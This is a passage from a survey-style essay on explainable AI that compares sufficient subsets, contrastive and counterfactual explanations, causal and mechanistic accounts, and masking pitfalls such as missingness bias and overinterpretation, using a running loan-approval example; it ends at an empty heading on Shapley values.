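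Chockler and Halpern's assumption that pixels are independent raises the same issue. It is false of real photographs of cats, where pixels showing an ear tend to come with pixels showing an eye. The assumption is much less of a problem when the question is only about the classifier, because an experimenter can set each pixel separately.

### Whether explainable AI needs the true causal model

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have ignored the right standard for judging them, the true structural causal model. This is the complete set of variables, equations and outside influences that govern a system. Karimi lists six questions: two about the data, two about how the machine-learning model works, and two about why it made one decision and what would have changed it. According to one theorem,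 the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six accurately and completely. According to another, anyone who uses a different causal model will get at least one answer wrong.

Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches what the true causal model predicts. The first theorem follows almost immediately, because anyone who has that model can produce its predictions. The second theorem also assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must give a wrong answer to at least one of them.

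Karimi replies that this is "not a tautology" but an ideal, comparable to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem. The comparison doesn't quite work. We can define prediction error without mentioning the Bayes optimal classifier, and then prove that no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. But Karimi gives no separate measure of a good explanation by which the causal model is best. Karimi therefore offers a definition, but no argument against someone who thinks that good explanations unify many cases or depend on the listener.

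The theorems are also weaker than the slogan. The second implies only that a wrong causal model fails on at least one question, which may not be Ben's. Two causal models could include the same lender's rule but differ on how people come to have low incomes, and both would explain equally well why the lender refused him.

Having the true causal model isn't enough for an explanation in the ordinary sense either. The lender's engineers already have the true model of the computation inside their neural network, because the weights and the program specify every equation, but they still want an explanation. Karimi accepts that people can't follow billions of low-level variables and wants researchers to group them into concepts that people understand. That seems right, but it means that a good explanation must do more than agree with the causal model.

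The argument is strongest when someone wants to act on an explanation, as the example of Ana's employer shows. Karimi grants that how much causal knowledge a person needs depends on their aim.

### Models as mathematical objects

Buijsman has since moved away from a causal reading. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* argues that a trained model is an abstract object, much like a mathematical function. A computer that runs the model goes through a causal process, but the model isn't the same thing as any particular computer or run, so strictly speaking, causation occurs in the runs and not in the model.

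Most of Woodward's account still applies after this change. We can still ask what the output would be for a different input, and the easiest way to find out is to run the model on it. But we lose the direction of explanation. We can deduce an input from an output, such as Ben's missing guarantor from his refusal, and software for generating counterfactuals routinely works back from a desired output to an input. Buijsman restores the direction by appealing to the order of execution, since any program has to read the form before it can return a result.

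The order of steps in a program doesn't give every explanation its direction. Mathematicians have proved that several common statistical definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, except in special cases such as when the groups have equal rates of the outcome being predicted. This theorem explains why a lender that satisfies one definition keeps violating another. The explanation doesn't depend on one program step coming before another, and Buijsman accepts that the direction of such explanations must come from something else.

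A defender of causes can reply that Ben wants to know about an event, a refusal by the lender's computer at a particular time, and that a function doesn't refuse anyone. Suppose a memory fault makes the computer refuse Ana. Her guarantor is still sufficient for approval according to the function, and no fact about the function explains why she was refused. Buijsman treats the possibility of malfunctions as a reason to distinguish the model from the machine, but it is equally a reason to say which of them we are explaining. The appeal to execution order also gets its direction from the causal processes in real computers, as Buijsman more or less concedes.

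Very little of this affects whether a subset is sufficient, because sufficiency depends only on the function. This matters more when we ask how the output came about.

### Two programs with the same subsets

One of the two programs for the lender's rule checks for a guarantor first, and the other checks income and record first. Each stops as soon as it can approve. They have the same contrastive subsets as well as the same sufficient ones. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) notes that we can apply actual causation to a classifier without knowing its internals, but if we do so here, we can't tell the two programs apart.

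Halpern's definition can distinguish them once we add variables for the intermediate steps. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. As it happens, Billy's rock never hits the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause.

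In the program that checks for a guarantor first, Ana's guarantor is like Suzy's rock. The income check never ran, so it never approved her. If we hold that fixed and remove her guarantor, she isn't approved. In the other program, the guarantor check never ran, so by the same reasoning her income and her record are the causes.

| How the program works | Ana's sufficient subsets | Actual causes among her entries |
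|---|---|---|
| checks guarantor first | guarantor; income and record | guarantor |
| checks income and record first | guarantor; income and record | income; record |
| runs both checks, then combines them | guarantor; income and record | guarantor with income; guarantor with record |

The difference could matter if Ana's guarantor entry turned out to be forged. All three programs would have approved her without it, but only the second approved her without reading it.

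### Mechanistic explanations

The middle column of the table shows what we can learn from inputs and outputs. To fill in the last column, we have to look inside the program. Philosophers known as the new mechanists hold that, in much of biology, we explain what a system does by identifying its parts, what each part does, and how they are organised. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies this approach to neural networks in three steps. Decomposition divides the network's task into smaller operations, localisation finds the parts that perform them, and recomposition puts the parts back together to test the account.

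Rabiza's best example is a 2021 study in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI examined how the image network InceptionV1 detects curves. They sorted the neurons in its first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. Simple edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these feed into the curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this description, and its curve detectors closely resembled the trained ones.

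Building a working copy from an account of a network's parts is a demanding test, because a wrong account probably wouldn't produce one. A sufficient subset of pixels can't pass this test, since it contains no instructions for building a copy. But the study explains how one network detects curves, which is very different from explaining why a network put a particular photograph in a particular class.

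Single neurons are often poor units for this work because they respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used a method called a sparse autoencoder to break down the activity of a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 patterns. Many of the patterns had a recognisable subject, such as DNA sequences or legal language. In a blind comparison, a human judge found the patterns much easier to interpret than the neurons. Switching on particular patterns also changed the model's output in predictable ways. Switching on a pattern is an intervention in Woodward's sense, made inside the model instead of on its input.

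Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the standard that such work has to meet. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's, layer by layer. The explanation "Look for a guarantor, and check income and record only if there isn't one" is behaviourally faithful to all three of the lender's programs, but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

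The higher standard has drawbacks. Someone outside the lender can test a subset by submitting forms, but needs the weights or the code to test a claim about mechanism. Rabiza adds that following such an explanation may take technical training, so Ben might get little from it. The results also depend on the researchers' assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that only a few of the model's concepts are active at once and that these combine by addition. An account of the model also leaves out the system around it, such as a loan officer who can overrule the model.

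Some critics doubt that neural networks are mechanisms, for much the same reason that Buijsman doubts they have causes. A full mechanistic explanation should describe physical parts, but a network is usually a set of matrix calculations that could run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies that describing the functional parts gives a "mechanism sketch", which leaves out the physical details but still limits what the hardware could be. Such a sketch is enough to distinguish the lender's programs, because each program's checks happen in the same order on any computer that runs it correctly.

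A neural network trained to follow the lender's rule might well resemble the third program, which runs both checks side by side. If Ana then asked which of her two sufficient subsets got her the loan, the correct answer would be that neither did so alone.

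## Judging the subset as an answer to "why this rather than that?"

Even someone who knows every cause of an outcome has to choose which ones to mention. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer there may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in another year, and the lack of stored food explains why it struck India rather than another country that also had a drought.

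### The difference condition

Lipton's difference condition requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q didn't happen. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones didn't. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, but only if Jones didn't also have untreated syphilis.

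Suppose Ben's sister Clara has a low income, a clean record and a guarantor, so the lender's model approves her. If Ben asks why the model refused him rather than Clara, the answer is that he has no guarantor. His low income was also a cause of his refusal, but Clara's income is just as low. Ben's minimal sufficient subset, "low income and no guarantor", therefore includes a fact that can't explain the difference. If he compares himself with Ana instead, both facts can explain the difference, because she has a high income and a guarantor.

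Ben is more likely to ask why the model refused him rather than approving him, a question that involves no second applicant. Lipton admits that the condition works smoothly only with two actual cases, and is hard to apply to questions such as why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. He suggests that the second case is usually a substitute. We would like to know what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy, but we can't observe that, so we look at Jones. With a trained model we don't need a substitute, because we can change an entry on Ben's form and run the model again.

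We still don't know which entry to change. If the model had approved Ben, would he have had a higher income or a guarantor? Lipton thinks questions like this, which reason from a different outcome back to different causes, are often too vague to answer, and that a specific foil makes them more precise. Comparing Ben with Clara holds his low income fixed, so only the guarantor is left to change.

### Whether people always have a foil in mind

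Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and concluded that people always want an explanation relative to some foil, even if they don't state it. The foil is usually what they expected to happen. Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, because the explainer can skip whatever the fact and the foil have in common. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it's enough to say that the animal has six legs.

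Why-questions probably don't always have a foil. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that they do, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. We could supply a foil by reading every plain question as "Why P rather than not-P?", but Miller, following Lipton, says that a full answer would then have to give all the causes of P. For the lender, it matters only that people often have a foil in mind, since an explanation that doesn't address it may include facts they didn't ask about.

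In *Contrastive explanation*, Miller (2021) separates questions about a hypothetical foil from "bi-factual" questions, which compare two actual cases, such as Ben and Clara. In one study, some intensive-care clinicians wanted to see past patients who had similar complaints but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller knew of no work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions. Most existing software for "why not?" questions returned an altered input without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil.

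### A loan model with three outcomes

The choice of foil matters more when a model has more than two outcomes. Suppose the lender adopts a new model that approves the same applicants as before, refers the others to a loan officer if their record is clean, and refuses everyone else. The new model refers Ben. It refers only applicants with a low income, a clean record and no guarantor, so his only minimal sufficient subset contains all three features.

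| Ben's question | Facts that rule out the foil | Changes that would bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| Why refer me rather than approve me? | low income and no guarantor | a high income, or a guarantor |
| Why refer me rather than refuse me? | clean record | a bad record |
| Why refer me rather than do anything else? | all three | any of the changes above |

The sufficient subset correctly answers the last question. But it includes one fact too many if Ben wants to know why he wasn't approved, and two too many if he wants to know why he wasn't refused. It also doesn't show which facts prevented approval and which one prevented refusal.

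Lipton describes a similar problem with a car that belches black smoke. A complete set of conditions sufficient for the smoke would include many that also keep the engine running, and an owner who removed one of these might stop the car from running at all. Ben could make the same mistake if he assumed all three facts in his subset were obstacles, since one of them is his clean record.

Some philosophers think a traditional theory of explanation can handle contrasts. David-Hillel Ruben argued in 1987 that we can explain why P happened rather than Q by explaining P and then explaining how P prevented Q. He called "why P rather than not-P" a "tedious pleonasm" for "why P". Dennis Temple similarly read "Why P rather than Q?" as "Why P and not Q?".

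The simplest version of this approach explains Ben's referral by giving all three facts and adding that the model can return only one result. This answer is true, but it is the same for both foils. Lipton also argued that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact itself. His preference for contemporary plays explained why he went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening. In the same way, Ben's clean record explains why the model referred him rather than refusing him, but it doesn't explain why the model referred him at all, because Ana also has a clean record and the model approves her.

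Christopher Hitchcock proposed an analysis that avoids this problem. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we explain P while taking for granted that one of the two happened. Given that the model either referred or refused Ben, his clean record is sufficient for referral. Given that it either referred or approved him, his low income and missing guarantor are sufficient. Ruben therefore seems right that a theory without special rules for contrasts can handle them. But the lender must first find out the foil, then look for a subset that is sufficient among the forms that get either the actual result or the foil.

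### How sufficient and contrastive subsets determine each other

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that we can work out the minimal sufficient subsets from the contrastive ones (minimal sets of features whose change can alter the output), and the reverse. Under the original two-outcome model, Ana has two of each:

- **Minimal sufficient subsets:** {guarantor} and {income, record}
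- **Contrastive subsets:** {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, record}

A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. To hit both of Ana's contrastive subsets, we can take the guarantor, which is in both, or take income from the first and the record from the second. These two choices are her minimal sufficient subsets. To hit both of those, we need the guarantor and either income or the record, and these are the contrastive subsets again.

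The general proof is short. Let S be any set of features on Ana's form.

1. Suppose S has no feature in common with some contrastive subset T. We can then alter the output by changing only T, which leaves S as it was, so S isn't sufficient.
2. Suppose S isn't sufficient. Then some form has the same values as Ana's in S but gets a different result. The features on which the two forms differ must include a contrastive subset, and S has no feature in common with it.

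So S is sufficient exactly when it hits (shares a feature with) every contrastive subset, and the minimal sufficient subsets are the minimal sets that do this. Similarly, a set of features is contrastive exactly when it hits every sufficient subset. If it misses one, changing its features can't alter the output. Conversely, if changing them can't alter the output, the remaining features form a sufficient subset that it misses.

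A feature found in every minimal sufficient subset is therefore a contrastive subset by itself, as Ben's income and guarantor each are. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient subset if and only if it belongs to some contrastive one. Ben's age, for example, belongs to no subset of either kind.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues point out that their theorem covers only the foil "any other result". In the three-outcome model, the only way to turn Ben's referral into a refusal is to change his record, but {record} isn't sufficient for referral. We can extend the theorem to a specific foil by requiring only that the subset rule out that foil. The proof still works with "the foil" in place of "a different result". In each row of the table above, the features in the middle column then form the minimal hitting set of the changes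 in the last column.

### Whether they are the same explanation

We can calculate each kind of subset from the other only if we have the complete list, so the two aren't always interchangeable as explanations. If the lender tells Ana only that her guarantor was enough, she can't work out whether she would still have got the loan without one.

Complete lists can be long. For a model trained on German credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues found an average of 59 minimal sufficient subsets and 67 contrastive ones per applicant. Across six datasets, the contrastive subsets were usually smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features, which the researchers suggest may make them easier to interpret. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), a computer can quickly find all the contrastive subsets for a decision tree, but the same isn't true of the sufficient ones.

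Even two complete lists would answer different questions. Ana wants to know what will keep her approval safe, and Ben wants to know what would have reversed his refusal. Either could get the answer from the other person's list only by working out hitting sets. It seems better to call the lists two explanations based on the same facts about the model.

Ben can't learn from either list that his clean record matters. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues propose a combined explanation that includes this information, called a conjunctive counterfactual explanation. For Ben, one would be "A high income would get you approved as long as your record stays clean, with or without a guarantor." The change to his income comes from a contrastive subset, and the condition about his record comes from a sufficient subset for the altered form. But these explanations can be long. On small neural networks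 trained on 21 datasets, the median explanation changed one feature but needed 17 others to stay fixed.

### Five kinds of counterfactual explanation

Researchers use "counterfactual explanation" for several different things. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) sort them into five kinds by listing nine properties that a method for producing them might have and proving which combinations are possible. A necessary reason consists of values the person has, without which the result would have been different. A sufficient reason consists of values that would have led to a different result. It is sufficient for avoiding the actual result, whereas a sufficient subset guarantees that result. The table gives the smallest examples for Ben under the original model.

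| Kind | What it picks out | For Ben | Always exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | values shared by everyone who gets this result | no guarantor | no |
| Local necessary | values of his that he can't change, keeping the rest, without altering the result | low income; no guarantor | no |
| Global sufficient | values that prevent this result for anyone | guarantor; high income and clean record | yes |
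| Sceptical sufficient | the same, using only values he doesn't have | guarantor | no |
| Credulous sufficient | new values that alter his result if the rest stays the same | high income; guarantor | yes |

A necessary reason may not exist. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of a program that chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it picks the cinema. It would have picked the beach on a hot day but still the cinema on a mild one, so "freezing" isn't a necessary reason, and neither is anything else. They prove that no method can always return an answer, draw it only from the person's own input values, and guarantee that every change to the values in the answer alters the result.

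When necessary reasons exist, Amgoud and Cooper think they suit people better because they are compact. The program picks the beach only on hot days, so "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing weather. Sufficient reasons must list each alternative, and this example has eight global sufficient reasons but only one global necessary reason. They base this view on earlier findings that people prefer short explanations, not on a comparison of the five kinds with real users.

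The advantage mostly disappears when features are numbers. If Ben's form lists an income of £21,000 and the cutoff is £30,000, an extra pound would not help him, so his income is no longer a necessary reason. "If you had earned £30,000" is a sufficient reason, and it gives him a figure to aim for.

Amgoud and Cooper also say that a set of features is "of no use to a human user" if it only guarantees that some change to those features would change the outcome, without specifying which. Contrastive subsets fit this description when features have more than two possible values. The verdict seems too harsh, because Ben would still learn that his income mattered, although he would need to know the new value before he could act on it.

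### Too many counterfactuals, and impossible ones

Nearly all existing software produces the credulous kind, and there are often many of them. For 3,755 predictions by tree-based models, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible features. With a limit of five minutes per prediction, they completed the list for 3,327. These lists had between 1 and 17,697 entries, with a median of 19. The software therefore determines which true statement Ben reads, much as the order of deletion determined which of Ana's two sufficient subsets was found. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, which helps when there are three or four but not when there are thousands.

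Some counterfactuals also require changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger. A designer can restrict the software to features people can change, but Amgoud and Cooper note that it may then find no counterfactual. Whether the change needs to be possible depends on what the person wants to do. "If you had been younger, you would have got the job" is useless as advice but valuable to someone who wants to contest the decision.

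### Adversarial examples

A more serious objection is that the method for finding counterfactual explanations also finds adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, show that both solve the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to M(x′) = y′ ≠ M(x)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, d a measure of the distance between them, and y′ the new class. If x is a loan application, the result might be "with an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan". If x is a photograph, the change may be a pattern of faint noise that explains nothing to a person looking at it.

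Wachter and colleagues knew about the overlap and gave two replies. First, researchers on adversarial examples used distance measures that favour small changes to many features, whereas explanations should change only a few. Second, the altered images didn't come from the space of real images, so they didn't represent possible worlds. Browne and Swift answer the first reply by citing work in which changing a single pixel fooled a network in most cases. They answer the second by pointing out that altered images still fool networks after being printed and photographed. They think the real difference is that "income" means something to the recipient, while the brightness of one pixel usually doesn't.

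This seems right, and it also applies to sufficient subsets made of pixels. But pixels can become informative once someone works out what they represent. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, then mapped the pixels that could each reverse its answer if changed alone. Many were at the edges of the image, where the generator tended to leave grey marks that real digits rarely had. They concluded that the model relied on this defect. Each single-pixel change was as small as an adversarial example, but together the changes helped to explain how the model recognised fakes.

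### Counterfactuals and causes

Lipton's condition requires a cause of the actual result, and a counterfactual doesn't always supply one. "Without your guarantor and your high income, the model would have refused you" is true of Ana. But the program that checks for a guarantor first never reads her income, so her income didn't cause its decision. Miller builds contrastive explanation on Halpern and Pearl's causal models, which can take account of this.

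As with Ana's employer, changing one fact in Ben's life may also change another entry on his form. If he takes a second job to raise his income and misses a repayment because of his new schedule, the model will refuse him again. If the counterfactual included "as long as your record stays clean", he would at least know about the condition.

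## How a correctly computed subset can mislead

"Ana's guarantor was enough for approval" is true, but Ana might take it to mean that her income was useless or that she would have been refused the loan without a guarantor, and neither conclusion follows. People often infer more from a subset than the test of sufficiency established, and some tests establish less than they seem to.

### Backups and cancellations

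We can see what a subset hides more easily when we already know how the model works. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses models with rules short enough to read. The first model scores film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. Sufficiency here means baseline sufficiency, with the other words masked.

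The model gives "The movie was good, it was actually nice" a score of 0.7, and the only minimal sufficient subset is {nice}. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good". "Nice" adds 0.7 if we restore it first and 0.1 if we restore it after "good", so its average is 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if we restore it first and nothing if we restore it after "nice".

The subset matches what the program did, since the program found "nice" and stopped before looking for "good". But it leaves out "good", which was a backup. Without "nice", the score would have dropped only to 0.6. The Shapley values show that "good" contributes to the score, but not whether the model needed both words. A different model that added 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would have the same Shapley values, yet its minimal sufficient subset would contain both words.

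Shapley values can also rank an unused word above a necessary one. The model scores the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" at 0.9, and the sufficient subset is {very, good}. The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and only 0.116 for "very", because "very" has no effect unless "good" is present.

We can mask the whole subset and run the model on the remaining features. If the output barely changes, those features could have produced it too.

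A subset can also mislead when inputs cancel out, and this is harder to notice. Another of the models scores a beer by adding the sentiments about its appearance, smell and taste, and limits the total to between −1 and 1. "Amazing" counts as 1, "good" as 0.6 and "bad" as −0.6. The review "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste" scores 1, and Camburu and colleagues give {amazing, appearance} as the subset. The subset omits the good smell and the bad taste because they cancel, although the model used both.

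The Shapley values do include them:

| Word | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| amazing | 0.52 |
| good | 0.40 |
| bad | −0.23 |
| smell | 0.15 |
| appearance | 0.12 |
| taste | 0.03 |

But a reader can't tell from these numbers that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancel exactly. "Smell" also gets five times the score of "taste", although the model treats all three aspects alike. With both explanations, a reader can work out that "good" and "bad" affect the score but offset each other.

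A judge can detect a cancellation by changing one omitted feature at a time in the complete input. If we delete "good" from the full review, the score falls to 0.4, so the word mattered. A robust test would also detect the cancellation, because the score drops if we keep "amazing appearance" but change the good smell to a horrible one. A robustly sufficient subset would therefore have to include "good" and "bad" as well. But robust sufficiency doesn't reveal backups, as Ana's guarantor shows.

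### Which subset the recipient gets

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone who is over 20 and borrowing for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three minimal sufficient subsets: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. If the lender sends only the first, the applicant can't tell whether the credit score played any role, even though it is arguably more important than age because it is enough for approval by itself.

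The order of greedy deletion may determine by accident which sufficient subset is reported, but a lender could also choose one deliberately. Suppose a model approves people who have a clean record or live in a favoured postcode. The lender's letters can truthfully tell everyone who meets both conditions that their clean record was sufficient, without ever mentioning the postcode.

To check whether a robustly sufficient subset is the only minimal one, we change each of its features in turn and leave the rest of the form alone. If every feature in the subset can reverse the output by itself, no other minimal subset exists, because any sufficient subset has to contain them all. If one of them can't, the rest of the form is sufficient without it, so another minimal subset leaves it out. Ben's subset is the only one, because changing either his income or his missing guarantor can reverse his output.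 Changing Ana's guarantor alone can't reverse hers, so she has another minimal subset that doesn't include it.

The lender could list every subset, but the list can be long. Ignatiev and colleagues found an average of 59 per applicant in German credit data. Some of these may effectively be duplicates. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) treats two explanations as equivalent if they cover the same possible inputs, and keeps one from each group of equivalent explanations. For example, if a form asks for both age and date of birth, a subset with the exact date of birth doesn't need the age.

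Biradar and colleagues instead offer three ways to combine all the minimal subsets into a score for each feature. The last column of the table is for the applicant who answered "yes" to all 21 questions when 11 were enough.

| Score | How it works | Ana's guarantor | Ana's income | Each of 21 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel index | counts the subsets that contain the feature | 1 | 1 | 184,756 |
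| Deegan-Packel index | the same, but a subset of size k counts as 1/k | 1 | 1/2 | 16,796 |
| Responsibility index | 1/k for the smallest subset that contains the feature | 1 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

All three measures give zero to Ana's age and to every other feature that is in no minimal subset. But the scores don't show which features belong together. Ana's income and record each score 1/2 on the second and third measures, and she can't tell from this that neither is enough without the other. In general, the subsets {a, b} and {c, d} produce the same scores as {a, c} and {b, d}. Biradar and colleagues prove that each measure is the only one with a certain list of desirable properties, but someone still has to choose the list. The scores therefore suit someone who wants to rank features, but not Ana, who wants to know what she can lose without changing the decision.

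### Masked inputs that distort the test

Baseline tests give the model inputs unlike any it was built for, and masking a feature can do more than remove information. Another of Camburu and colleagues' models scores only the smell of a beer, and assigns each sentiment word to the nearest aspect that the review mentions. It gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3, because of "peculiar". Masking "Tastes" leaves smell as the nearest aspect to "horrible", so the score drops to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar". The subset {peculiar, smell} is the better explanation here, because in the complete review the model ignores what the writer thought of the taste.

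Masking can also create misleading subsets. In another example, a similar model scores only taste, and the review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." If we mask everything except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", that "amazing" attaches to the taste because "smell" is gone. The two words are therefore a minimal sufficient subset, although the second "amazing" had nothing to do with how the model scored the complete review. The Shapley values are more helpful this time, at 0.42 for the first "amazing" and only 0.08 for the second. The earlier beer review has the same problem. Under the model's rules, {amazing, smell} is also sufficient, because "amazing" attaches to the smell once "appearance" is gone.

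Real networks make similar mistakes. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a network to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly labelled one scan "tumour", but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy". Researchers call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias.

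A sufficiency test that blacks out the omitted pixels can be wrong in two ways when the network returns "healthy" for nearly any image with enough black in it. The pixels that show a tumour may fail the test, so the software keeps adding pixels that the network didn't need. For a healthy scan, almost any small part of the image may pass.

Researchers measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs. If p(c) is the share of complete inputs that get class c and q(c) is the share of masked ones, the bias is

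Σ q(c) ln(q(c) / p(c))

summed over the classes. It is zero if the shares don't change. If the network labels half of the complete scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, it is about 0.37. The measure can miss errors that balance out, such as equal numbers of scans switching each way.

Remedies include filling the gaps with realistic content instead of black, retraining the model on masked inputs, and changing its design. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) takes the last approach, using vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It cites earlier evidence that masking large regions harms them less than it harms convolutional networks, an older design that builds up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The brain-scan network was a vision transformer, however, so this design doesn't fully solve the problem.

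Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs much less computation and adjusts the model's output scores without changing the model. It replaces the list of scores z with Wz + b, where W and b are trained so that a masked input gets the class the model gave the complete input. With this correction, the features that SHAP ranked highly on the brain scans were better at preserving the model's original confidence by themselves. But some of this improvement follows from the training objective, since preserving the original class under masking is close to what the test measures. An explanation found this way also describes the corrected model rather than the one that made the decision.

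Anyone judging a subset should at least check which class the model gives to a completely masked input, and whether the subset still passes with a different mask. If it passes with a black mask but fails with a grey one, the result depends on the mask. In their 2019 paper on backward selection, Carter and colleagues found that replacing features with zeros changed predictions more than replacing them with averages, while averages and randomly sampled values had roughly the same effect.

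### Confident classifications from meaningless pixels

The best-known warning about sufficient subsets of pixels is *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020). They say a classifier overinterprets an image if it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people.

They first tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each picture, they used backward selection to keep the 5% of pixels that mattered most to the network's prediction, and set the rest to zero. One network, ResNet18, classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the complete pictures. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than chance. The networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the complete pictures. Four people classified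 100 of the reduced images and averaged 19.2% correct, when guessing would give 10%.

The results were similar on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A network called Inception v3 needed only 9% of a photograph on average to reach 90% confidence. For a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

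Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels. These networks correctly classified about 95% of similarly reduced test images, which the researchers take as proof that the pixels contain real patterns in the data. The result doesn't quite prove this, because the original network's predictions guided the selection, so the positions of the pixels may themselves reveal the class. Subsets selected with one kind of network also worked well for training and testing another kind, but much less well on other networks already trained on complete images. A second ResNet18 trained on complete images correctly classified only 25.8% of the subsets selected for the first.

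Later work makes the result harder to interpret. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) took four random ImageNet photographs and five random labels, including "gibbon" and "shovel", and searched each photograph for pixels sufficient for each label. For each of the 20 combinations, it found a subset that gave the label more than 90% confidence. If a photograph the network never called a shovel contains pixels sufficient for "shovel", the existence of sufficient pixels can't show why the network chose its label.

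Twenty combinations is a small test, but the problem is real. It comes from blank backgrounds, not from sufficiency in general. If the allowed images include the original photograph, no subset of its pixels can be robustly sufficient for "shovel", because the original has the subset's pixel values and gets a different label.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) compared small sufficient sets of pixels for 15 ImageNet models. The average size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image, depending on the model, and different models sometimes relied on completely different parts of the same photograph. For all 15 models, the sets were larger on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones (12.2% versus 7.5% for one model).

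Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where misclassified images had smaller subsets, and took this to mean that small subsets indicate unreliable decisions. The two studies used different pictures, models and search methods. Carter and colleagues also required a minimum confidence, while Kelly and colleagues only required the same top label. Until someone tests which of these differences explain the opposite results, the size of a subset isn't a reliable sign that a classification is wrong.

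The search method may also affect how meaningless a subset looks. Kelly and colleagues report that the sets their tool finds almost always overlap the object a person would outline. Their tool starts from large blocks of the image and narrows them down, whereas the original form of backward selection removes pixels one by one and can leave scattered dots.

### Bad explanation or bad model?

Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation should consist of meaningless pixels. A method that favours sensible-looking explanations could lead people to trust a model they should reject. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists already suspected cancer. A subset of the ruler's pixels would be a good explanation of that classifier, even though the classifier is flawed.

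This seems right, but it assumes that the model relies on those pixels when given the whole image, which a test on a black background doesn't establish. We can check by changing the pixels in the complete photograph and by putting the same pattern into other photographs. For example, the subset for one picture of a giant panda included bamboo. If the network no longer recognises the panda after we remove the bamboo, and labels other pictures "giant panda" when we add bamboo to them, the subset has exposed a fault in the model. If neither change has any effect, the subset is probably an artefact of masking.

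Even with the second outcome, the model would have a flaw, because it would still give confident answers to images that are 95% blank. Carter and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by averaging several networks, or by randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and use. Random deletion slightly lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary images but raised it from 75% to 80% on corrupted ones.

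### The dispute over Shapley values

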